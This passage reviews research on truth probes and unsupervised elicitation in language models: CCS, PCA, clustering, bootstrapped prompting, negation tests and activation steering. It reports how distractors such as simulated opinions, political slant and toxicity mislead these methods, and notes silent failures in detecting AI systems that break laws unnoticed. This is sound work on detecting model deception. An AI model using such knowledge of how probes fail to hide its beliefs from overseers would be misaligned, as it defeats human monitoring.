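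With the modified prompt on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while answering the other questions well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The plot of the activations had four clusters, one for each combination of correct choice and company or non-company, so a method could divide them by either feature.

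Alice gives no verdict on the final text, so matching words can't explain this result as they can the previous one. The model has to infer her answer from the topic and her habits. This result is therefore better evidence that a probe can pick up a simulated character's answer, although a probe could get the same score by combining correctness with whether the text is about a company, without representing any opinion.

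It is also debatable which answer counts as true. Each contrast pair completes a sentence about what Alice says. If the text is about a company and Alice reliably avoids that answer, the true sentence is the one in which she gives the wrong topic. Farquhar and colleagues grade the CCS probes on the topic, so the probes that score near 0% on companies are wrong by that standard, but they may be right about the sentence. This shows how easily an unsupervised method can learn a different distinction from the one its user intended, but it doesn't clearly show that a character's falsehood displaces the model's representation of the facts.

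The result has been hard to reproduce. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with both prompts. CCS probes on T5-11B did much better on companies than on other topics with either prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as the probes mostly detecting whether the topic is a company. Laurito and colleagues tried the experiment on three models and could not replicate the original finding. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition, a few performed at chance, and none scored near 0% on companies.

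The models' own answers did change. The table shows the accuracy Laurito and colleagues measured when they asked the models directly instead of using probes.

| Model | Companies, default | Companies, Alice avoids them | Other topics, default | Other topics, Alice avoids companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

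All three models usually gave the wrong topic for companies, as Alice would. Yet PCA on Mistral-7B's activations identified the correct topic on every company question, which is what truth probes are meant to do when a model's output is false. Laurito and colleagues think the difference from Chinchilla is most likely due to model size, since a model with a tenth of the parameters may represent Alice's bias less prominently. This is still a guess, because the comparison covers only one 70-billion-parameter model and a few small ones.

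### Three ordinary ways to word a question

The last of these experiments adds no distractor. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues compared three wordings that a researcher might plausibly choose:

- The default wording gives only the question, the proposed answer and the request to judge it.
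- The "professor" wording first explains that a Professor Smith has instructions to interpret questions literally, research the answers carefully and avoid common myths.
- The "literal" wording keeps those instructions and leaves out the professor.

The professor text comes from the TruthfulQA paper, which reported that it improved models' answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it word for word so that they couldn't be accused of searching for a prompt that gave the result they wanted.

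On Chinchilla, the default wording gave the lowest accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal wording helped as well as the professor wording did, so the improvement did not depend on naming a character. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B was mostly at chance with every wording.

An instruction to take questions literally could make even a faithful truth probe more accurate. The instruction comes before the question, so it changes the activations, and it might lead the model to work out the answer more carefully. Farquhar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they argue that the instruction shouldn't matter if the methods detected knowledge.

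Laurito and colleagues have data that help to separate these possibilities. They found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and thought many of its questions were ambiguous, so they used CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions. These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
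| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The instructions did not make the correct answers easier to read for a probe trained with labels, since logistic regression did equally well with all three wordings. They also did not improve Mistral's direct answers, which were 72% correct by default, 71% with the literal wording and 65% with the professor. The most likely explanation is that the instructions made correctness more salient. Laurito and colleagues instead describe a change in the knowledge that the model simulates, but the steady score of logistic regression does not particularly support that reading.

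On either account, researchers can tell that the literal wording is better here because they have the correct answers. Without those answers, they would have no principled way to choose among the three wordings, and the most ordinary-looking one was the worst.

### Is the sentiment of a film review a truth?

Several of these tests use labels that most people wouldn't call truths, such as whether a review is positive, which is a judgement, or what topic a text covers, which is a classification. Someone who thinks models have a general truth direction could object that these tests contained no truth for the probes to find, so failure on film reviews isn't evidence about how probes do on statements such as "Paris is in France".

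The objection doesn't work as a defence of CCS. Burns and colleagues convert every task into a question with two possible answers, so their method is meant to detect whether the appended answer is correct. For example, "The sentiment of this example is positive" is a claim that can be right or wrong. Their evidence for the method also includes results on film reviews and topic classification, so anyone who rejects those datasets as tests of CCS must also discount the successes reported on them.

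The objection is stronger against broader conclusions. Judging a review requires combining many words across a long text, so sentiment may be much less salient in a model's activations than the falsehood of a simple factual statement. A distractor that is more salient than sentiment may therefore still be less salient than factual truth. The BoolQ results partly address this, because the questions have yes-no answers grounded in a passage, and the random word and Alice's opinion usually distracted the probes there too. But the passage supplies the answer, so BoolQ tests reading more than stored knowledge. TruthfulQA tests factual knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues changed the instructions there without planting a distractor. Their experiments therefore show that unsupervised methods can miss the answer users want, but not how easily a distractor could hide a direction for factual truth.

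### Removing the distractor by clustering

If a distractor divides the data into obvious groups, it may be possible to find those groups and cancel the distractor before fitting a probe. Laurito and colleagues call their version of this cluster normalization. It changes the normalization step of CCS and needs no labels:

1. Collect the activations at the last token for both members of each contrast pair.
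2. Average the two vectors in each pair.
3. Sort the pairs into clusters according to these averages. The clustering method they use, HDBSCAN, does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
4. Normalize each cluster separately, in the same way that CCS ordinarily normalizes the whole dataset.
5. Fit CCS or PCA to the normalized vectors as usual.

The averaging in step 2 is meant to preserve the truth signal. One member of each pair is correct and the other is wrong, so correctness should cancel in the average, while "banana" remains because it appears in both.

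The four-number example from the previous section shows why this works. Its second number records the random word, its third records whether the appended answer is correct, and its fourth, which misled PCA, is the exclusive-or of the random word and the appended answer. The table leaves out the rescaling.

| Correct answer | Random word | Average of the pair | Pair difference, ordinary normalization | Pair difference, cluster normalization |
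|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Banana | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 6) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| yes | Shed | (0, −4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −6) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| no | Banana | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 6) | (0, 0, −2, 0) |
| no | Shed | (0, −4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, −6) | (0, 0, −2, 0) |

The averages form one cluster for "Banana" and one for "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, the fourth number is 3 in every "Yes" vector and −3 in every "No" vector, so subtracting the cluster's averages removes it and leaves only correctness for the probe to find.

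Laurito and colleagues fitted probes to film reviews this way and tested them on held-out reviews. They went back to ordinary normalization for the test because they wanted a direction that would work on new data without matching that data to an old cluster. Average accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B was as follows:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
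| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Clustering thus closed more than half the gap in three of the four cases and did almost nothing in the fourth. The pattern was similar across six models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and clustering helped less against Alice's opinion than against random words. On Phi-2, clustering made the probes worse in the Alice experiment.

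The method assumes that the averages contain no information about the correct answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs more investigation. This assumption could fail for film reviews. Both members of a pair contain the same review, so if the model represents the review's sentiment strongly at the last token, the averages could split into positive and negative reviews. In a cluster of positive reviews, the answer "positive" is always correct, so subtracting the average of the vectors for that answer would remove correctness along with everything else they share. The improved scores suggest that this mostly didn't happen here, but a user without labels couldn't check.

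A distractor that is usually right would cause a milder form of the same problem. Laurito and colleagues gave Alice random opinions, whereas real experts tend to be correct. If she were right 90% of the time, correctness would keep only 36% of its variance within each cluster before rescaling, because her opinion would account for the rest. Other features could then overtake it more easily. Clustering is least suited to removing the views of informed people, which are the distractors that matter most for truth probes.

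Clustering also made almost no difference on the three wordings of the CommonClaim questions, leaving PCA's scores unchanged and moving those of CCS by at most one point. Every question in a given condition has the same instructions, so there are no groups to separate. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. Like Farquhar and colleagues, they used models available by 2024 and distractors they designed themselves, so Canavan and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with more realistic datasets and a wider range of methods.

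## Experiments where truth competes with politics, toxicity and agreement

Random words are unlikely to appear in the data people want to use truth probes on, but political slant, rude language and expert opinion are common. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods meant to find the truth also pick up these features instead of correctness. They tried unsupervised probes, prompting methods and probes fitted on easy labelled questions, and none worked reliably.

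### Labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones

The experiments simulate a researcher who can't check the answers that matter. For each task, this researcher has a language model, hard questions without labels, and labelled examples of a much easier task. Canavan and colleagues knew the answers to the hard questions but used them mainly to score the methods on a separate test set. The methods had no information about which distractors the data contained.

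The experiments with distractors used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. The model had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

| Method | Labels it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | none | Compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the model's next word |
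| Bootstrapped prompting | none | Adds examples to the prompt with the model's own predictions as labels, then repeats with the new predictions |
| CCS and PCA | none | Choose a direction from the contrast pairs, as in the earlier experiments |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy task | Fits a probe on statements that one number is larger than another |
| Combined probe | easy task | Minimizes a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard questions and a supervised loss on easy ones |
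| Ensemble | none or easy task | Adds up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 probes |
| Supervised probe | hard task | Fits a probe on the correct answers, as a ceiling |

Bootstrapped prompting is related to internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), but takes less compute. ICM searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Simple versions of this idea can work well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a companion study by some of the same researchers, prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. But that study used roughly balanced data without a prominent rival feature, and Canavan and colleagues removed those conditions.

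Canavan and colleagues used labels from the hard task to make two choices. They read the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems, and they gave each unsupervised probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. A user without labels would sometimes choose a worse layer or the wrong sign, so these results probably overstate how well the unsupervised probes work.

### A professor, exclamation marks and a change of tense

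The first dataset uses GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each prompt contains a problem, two solutions written by language models, and the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. One solution is right and the other is wrong. Canavan and colleagues then picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it a distracting feature:

- For agreement, they added a line in which the user is unsure but reports that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches the chosen solution.
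- For punctuation, they added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to the chosen solution.
- For tense, they rewrote the chosen solution in the past or future.

The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Some surface changes to the text had fairly little effect on this dataset. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 when the tense changed.

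Unlike punctuation or tense, the professor's answer is evidence, as Alice's expert verdict was. The professor is right only half the time in the data, but the prompt doesn't include this fact. Suppose the model gives the first solution a 60% chance of being right, and the prompt then includes a professor's agreement with the second. If the model treats professors as right 90% of the time, the odds for the first solution fall from 6:4 to 6:36, or about a 14% chance. A truth probe that read this estimate perfectly would also shift toward the professor's answer.

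A small model that can't write out its working is probably unsure about many of these problems, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the professor's answer changing what the model represents as correct, rather than from the probe reading the wrong feature. Testing only problems that the model answers confidently without the professor would help separate these explanations, because the professor's answer should affect the model's estimate much less on those problems. A probe could also just match the professor's number to a solution, much as it could match Alice's word in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

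### When the prompt asks for one thing and the methods return another

LIAR is a set of political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues used the same statements in two versions of a task. In one, the model had to judge the claim that the statement is politically left-wing, and in the other, the claim that it is factually correct.

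When the question in the prompt was about politics, the predictions agreed more with political stance, as they should. When the question was about factual correctness, the predictions of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except the ensembles of PCA components still agreed more with political stance. This result is more worrying than the one with the professor, because in this dataset a statement's political slant does not indicate whether it is true, and nobody added the slant to mislead a probe.

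Zero-shot prompting, which asks the model about accuracy without fitting a probe, was among the methods that followed political stance more than accuracy. The failure therefore can't come only from choosing the wrong direction in the activations. If the model treats statements from one side as more credible, a probe that follows political stance may be reading something close to what the model represents as true.

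Another possibility is that the model has learned little about these statements. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025), nine conventional text classifiers reached a weighted F1 score of at most about 0.64 when sorting LIAR statements into two classes (F1 accounts for both wrongly included and wrongly omitted items, and 1 is perfect). Some were over 99% accurate on their training statements but did much worse on new ones. These scores suggest that a statement's wording reveals little about its accuracy, so a model needs the relevant facts. Llama may have learned some of them in training and so could score higher than these classifiers, but a model with 8 billion parameters may often lack them.

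If the activations contain almost no information about whether statements are accurate, a probe would find political stance because there is little truth signal to find, rather than because stance masks it. The PCA ensembles are some evidence that the activations do contain this information, since their predictions agreed more with factual correctness than with stance. But a method could do that and still be inaccurate, for example by agreeing with the fact-checkers on 55% of statements and with the stance labels on 50%.

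The third dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from a news site, labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. In one task, the claim to judge is that a comment is sexually explicit. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as much as sexual explicitness, even though the prompt was only about sexual explicitness. This is a classification task, like judging the sentiment of a film review, but a method that tracks toxicity still gives the wrong answer for every comment that is insulting but not sexual.

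The exceptions differ between the two datasets. The PCA ensembles avoided the distractor only on LIAR, and bootstrapped prompting avoided it only on Civil Comments. Someone with a new dataset and no labels could not tell which of these methods to trust.

### Does salience explain the pattern?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the methods mostly return whichever feature is more salient to the model, which would explain all three results. On this account, the professor's agreement is more salient than punctuation or tense, political leaning is more salient than factual correctness, and toxicity is more salient than sexual explicitness. They did not measure salience separately, so their evidence that agreement is more salient than tense is that agreement disrupted the methods more.

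A researcher could measure salience independently fairly easily. Before fitting any probe, they could calculate how much of the variation in each dataset's pair differences comes from the distractor and how much comes from correctness. If salience explains the failures, the ratio should predict how much each distractor lowers accuracy. The ordering of the three GSM8K distractors can't test this by itself, because it also matches how much evidence each distractor seems to offer about the answer. For example, a professor's opinion, unlike tense, is relevant to a maths problem.

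The measurement would have to use pair differences rather than activations. As in the "Banana" example, a distractor stays in the pair difference only if the model combines it with the appended answer. Representing whether "True" agrees with the professor clearly helps a model predict the next word, but representing whether "True" picks out the solution in the past tense helps little. Tense could therefore account for a lot of variation in the activations without interfering with CCS and PCA.

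Some outside evidence fits the hypothesis. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test designed to be impossible. The researchers made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, counted that poem as the better one, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The paper predicted this failure on the grounds that a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so the argument is less circular than one that infers salience from the failures. However, the poem prompt never mentioned the wanted feature, while the LIAR prompt explicitly asked for factual correctness and still didn't elicit it.

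Kim, Evans and Schein report in *Linear representations of political perspective emerge in large language models* that models represent political perspective linearly, so a linear probe could plausibly pick up politics on LIAR. The hypothesis also requires politics to be more salient than truth, which their result doesn't establish.

The results support a weaker claim than the one about salience, namely that some natural features displace the answer the prompt asks for and others barely affect it. Salience is a reasonable explanation for CCS and PCA, given how they choose a direction. It fits zero-shot prompting less well, because that method doesn't search the activations for a prominent feature.

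### What labels on easy questions leave open

The easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels, but these can't rule out professors, politics or toxic language as distractors, because Canavan and colleagues fitted the probe on simple comparisons of numbers, which contain none of them. Similarly, Jayabahu's ally trials couldn't separate the secret bit from the prescribed answer.

To see what can go wrong, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for agreement with the professor. In the easy data, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In the hard data, the text with the correct answer is at (1, 6) if the professor is right and at (1, −6) if the professor is wrong. In each case, the text with the incorrect answer has both signs reversed. The table compares two possible probe directions.

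| Direction | Easy true and false statements | Correct answer, professor right | Correct answer, professor wrong | CCS loss on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.072 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 and −1 | 4 | −2 | 0.007 |

Both directions give identical scores on every easy statement, so easy data can't distinguish them. On the hard questions, the second direction always matches the professor's answer, which is right half the time. A preference for small weights would favour (1, 0) here. In a real model, though, the features don't lie neatly along separate axes, and the direction that best separates true and false number comparisons may overlap with the one for agreement.

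A probe trained on this easy task could also learn to compare the two numbers without representing truth, because a statement that one number is larger than another is true exactly when the first number is larger. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other simple datasets from Marks and Tegmark, which should make this shortcut less useful. Preliminary results on GSM8K were similar with these additions, which suggests that the narrowness of the easy task wasn't the main problem.

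A combination of the two kinds of method could use the unlabelled hard data to identify the features that matter in the task and the easy labels to exclude the irrelevant ones. This helps only if the distractor fits the easy labels worse than correctness does, or if it is weaker than correctness to begin with. In the example above, both directions fit the easy labels equally well, and the CCS loss is about ten times lower for the direction that follows the professor, so minimizing the sum of the two losses would choose the wrong direction.

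### Adding up many probes

Ensembles combine several probes in the hope that one of the salient features they read is the right one. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from either random probes or the leading PCA components and set the weights in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, using each to label the training questions. If a probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the questions, it gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers.

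Consensus among random probes tends to favour the same prominent feature that misleads PCA. In the "Banana" example, the pair differences were 2 or −2 for correctness and 6 or −6 for the combination of the random word and the appended answer. A probe that weights these two differences at random classifies the questions by the random word about 80% of the time, so the majority of such probes would usually agree on the random word instead of correctness.

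The other scheme uses easy labels to set the weights. A probe's weight grows exponentially with its AUROC on the number comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This can give more weight to a less prominent component that tracks truth, provided that the component that separates correct from incorrect number comparisons also separates correct from incorrect answers on the hard task.

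PCA ensembles helped on LIAR, perhaps because information about accuracy was spread over several components that a single direction missed, but they did not help on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes so that each one's scores varied equally, to stop the most prominent directions from dominating the sum, but this made results worse on the maths problems with the professor. The prominent directions must have carried some useful information there, so suppressing them can remove information about truth along with the distractor.

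Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on those problems either. One likely reason is that the professor's number changes from problem to problem, so the texts in which the professor backs the first solution may not form a clear cluster.

### Failures that nobody would see

A probe can also miss its target without any planted distractor if the fitting data are imbalanced or contain questions with no right answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When all the GSM8K solutions in the fitting data were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with balanced data. This was expected, because normalization then removes the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the appended answers. The same argument applies when all the solutions are incorrect,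 yet there the two methods did as well as with balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. A more realistic task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the fitting examples were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the small one. To test questions with no right answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions and used the larger model. Ideally the scores would be extreme for the maths and intermediate for the opinions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was about as confident on both. CCS partly sorted the items by whether they were maths or politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

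A person using bootstrapped prompting on political questions might not notice this, because the labels would be confident and consistent with each other, which is what the method is designed to produce. A low CCS loss wouldn't be reassuring either, since the misleading direction has the lower loss in the professor example. Good results on easy labelled questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because both directions do equally well on them.

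Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could label such cases for a test, and the method might do well on ordinary benchmarks but miss the cases it was built to find. Moral questions pose a related problem because people disagree about the correct labels, which is partly why Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. If the resulting labels followed political leaning instead, nobody could tell from their coherence, and critics could dispute any labels used to check them.

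It is uncertain how often this would happen with current systems. The experiments with distractors used one small base model, and Farquhar and colleagues had found that an instruction-trained model resisted random words better than the same model without that training. A larger model might also know more about the LIAR statements and solve the maths problems more confidently. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, and they acknowledge that mixing maths with political opinions is artificial. In the command data, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could separate some of them by authorship instead of safety.

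Bootstrapping has also had mixed results outside these datasets. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* examines seven aspects of truth-seeking behaviour and includes a consistency method based on bootstrapping, which it credits to Canavan, Shrivastava and Roger. The method was one of several that worked for one or a few aspects. Apart from changes to the system prompt, no intervention worked robustly across the aspects.

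## Negation tests and the case for a general truth direction

Correct labels for ordinary facts don't guarantee that a probe reads truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fitted labelled probes that worked on topics missing from the fitting data, but similar probes did worse than chance on statements containing "not". Later researchers found directions that also work on negated statements, and shifting a model's activations along some of them changes its answers.

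### A probe that handles new topics but not negation

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. One false statement is "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Their probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could pick up patterns that a linear probe can't. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they studied OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B and read activations from five layers in the second half of each model. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't score well just by learning facts about one topic, such as which animals live in water.

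Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities and kept the best of ten probes for each test. Accuracy on held-out topics was 69% to 88%, except for capitals, where it was 97% because those statements overlap with the ones about cities.

They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation reverses every label, and about half of the negated statements are true.

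| Test statements | Fitting data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Plain statements on other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Plain statements on other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All plain statements and negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Plain statements on other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Plain statements on other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
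| Negated companies | All plain statements and negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Five of the six probes fitted only on plain statements scored below 50% on negated ones. Accuracy never rose above 63%, even when the fitting data included negated statements from another topic and the plain versions of the test statements.

The probe at layer 60 was 82.6% accurate on facts. If it ignored "not", it would label each negated statement the same as its plain version and be only about 17% accurate on negated facts. If it labeled every negated statement false, it would be about 50% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 41%, between the two, so "not" had some effect on the probe's scores but did not change them correctly.

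CCS also failed this test. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted it to pairs of a statement and its negation, as they report in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work. Linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but an accuracy of only 53% to 56%, the kind of outcome that Farquhar and colleagues' theorems allow. In two of the three layers, nonlinear probes detected which statement in the pair was negated. Normalization is meant to hide this difference, but it equalizes only the average and spread of the two groups, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences.

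Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the supervised probes had learned some feature that matches truth in the training data but not beyond it. They also argue on conceptual grounds that people can't label enough kinds of statements to rule out every such feature.

### Reading association instead of truth

Marks and Tegmark suggest one feature that would behave this way, "close association". Paris is closely associated with France but not with Japan.

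| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

A probe that read only association would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one. A real probe would more likely read a mixture of truth and association. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second number is $a$ if the city and country are closely associated and $-a$ if not. The difference in means between true and false statements then points along $(1, a)$ for plain statements and $(1, -a)$ for negated ones. A probe fit on plain statements gives true negated statements a score of $1 - a^2$ and false negated statements a score of $a^2 - 1$.

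| Strength of association, $a$ | Score of a true negated statement | Angle between the two directions | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 53° | Correct |
| 1 | 0 | 90° | No separation |
| 3 | −8 | 143° | Inverted |

If we fit the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association cancels out and the difference in means points along (1, 0), whatever the value of $a$. So adding negations to the fitting data should help even with other kinds of statement.

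*Represented but misread* (2026) found that in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes fitted on simple geographic statements scored false negated statements higher, on average, than true ones. Their d′ (the average score of true statements minus that of false ones, in standard deviations) was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus.

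The base models' activations did contain the right answer, since other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly. But Apertus's answers to the negated statements were also inverted, with a d′ of −0.88, so the inverted probe may have read something that the model relied on. This is a guess, because the study did not check whether the answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

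### Simpler statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark replied to the negation test with cleaner data. Some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements are debatable. Levinstein and Herrmann mention one which claims that humans have five senses. Marks and Tegmark instead wrote short statements from fixed templates:

- a city is, or is not, in a country
- a Spanish word means, or does not mean, an English word
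- one number between 51 and 99 is larger, or smaller, than another
- two statements about cities joined by "and" or "or"

The datasets also avoid some easy cues. False statements about cities name each country as often as the true ones do, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the statements joined by "and", each half has a 71% chance of being true, so the whole statement is true about half the time.

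They plotted the leading principal components of these activations for three LLaMA-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". This would happen if the prominent feature were whether the first number is larger, since a larger first number makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both kinds of comparison.

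Layer depth had a similar effect. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. In the example above, this would correspond to $a$ falling from well above 1 to well below it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that probes fitted on plain facts label negations backwards in layers 4 to 10 but work on them in the middle layers.

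Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models and later layers represent more abstract features, possibly including truth. They read the full stop in a middle layer, while Levinstein and Herrmann read the word before the full stop, and only in layers near the end of their model. The difference in layers may also help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's poor results.

### Transfer between datasets

If a probe reads truth, it should still work on statements whose topic and structure differ from those it was fitted on. Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression, difference in means and CCS to fit probes on plain city statements, on "larger" comparisons, and on each of these together with its opposite. They then tested the probes on all their datasets, including more varied and sometimes ambiguous statements from earlier studies.

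Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on the other datasets. For cities, most of the gain came from negated Spanish translations, so the probes might only have learned something about the word "not". The gain for number comparisons is harder to explain this way, because a probe fitted on both "larger" and "smaller" did better on datasets unrelated to numbers, as we'd expect if the second dataset cancels a feature that had made the probe less accurate.

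Probes also transferred better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, every method fitted on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Difference in means did worse than the other methods on the smallest model and about as well on the two larger ones. Marks and Tegmark could not explain one exception, which was that difference in means did poorly on the largest model when fitted on plain and negated statements about cities, though it did well when fitted on number comparisons.

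### Ruling out the likelihood of the text

Negation also helps to separate truth from likelihood. The two were strongly correlated on the plain statements, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. On the negated versions the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore tend to misclassify negated statements.

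Marks and Tegmark also deliberately built probes for likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and ended each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on plain Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where probable statements tend to be false.

By contrast, difference-in-means probes fitted on plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% on negated Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the largest one. Neither likelihood nor close association can explain these scores, because both predict the wrong answer for most of those translations. But these results don't rule out either explanation for a probe fitted only on plain statements, where likelihood and association usually agree with truth.

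### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether a model uses what the probes read, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a probe on one dataset, such as statements about cities.
2. Scale its direction so that adding it to the average false activation gives the same probe score as the average true activation.
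3. Give the model two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new translation to judge.
4. Add the scaled direction to the activations at the end of a false translation, or subtract it for a true one.
5. Record the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

They report the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose this difference in probabilities averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is $(0.42 + 0.6)/1.2 = 0.85$. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

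| Fitting data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Plain and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Plain and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
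| Plain and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likelihood | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These are large effects for directions fitted on statements about cities or numbers and applied to Spanish vocabulary. They make it hard to argue that the probes only detect a by-product of the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark also fitted the directions without prompting the model to judge whether the statements were true, so the fitting didn't select for a direction that produces the word "TRUE".

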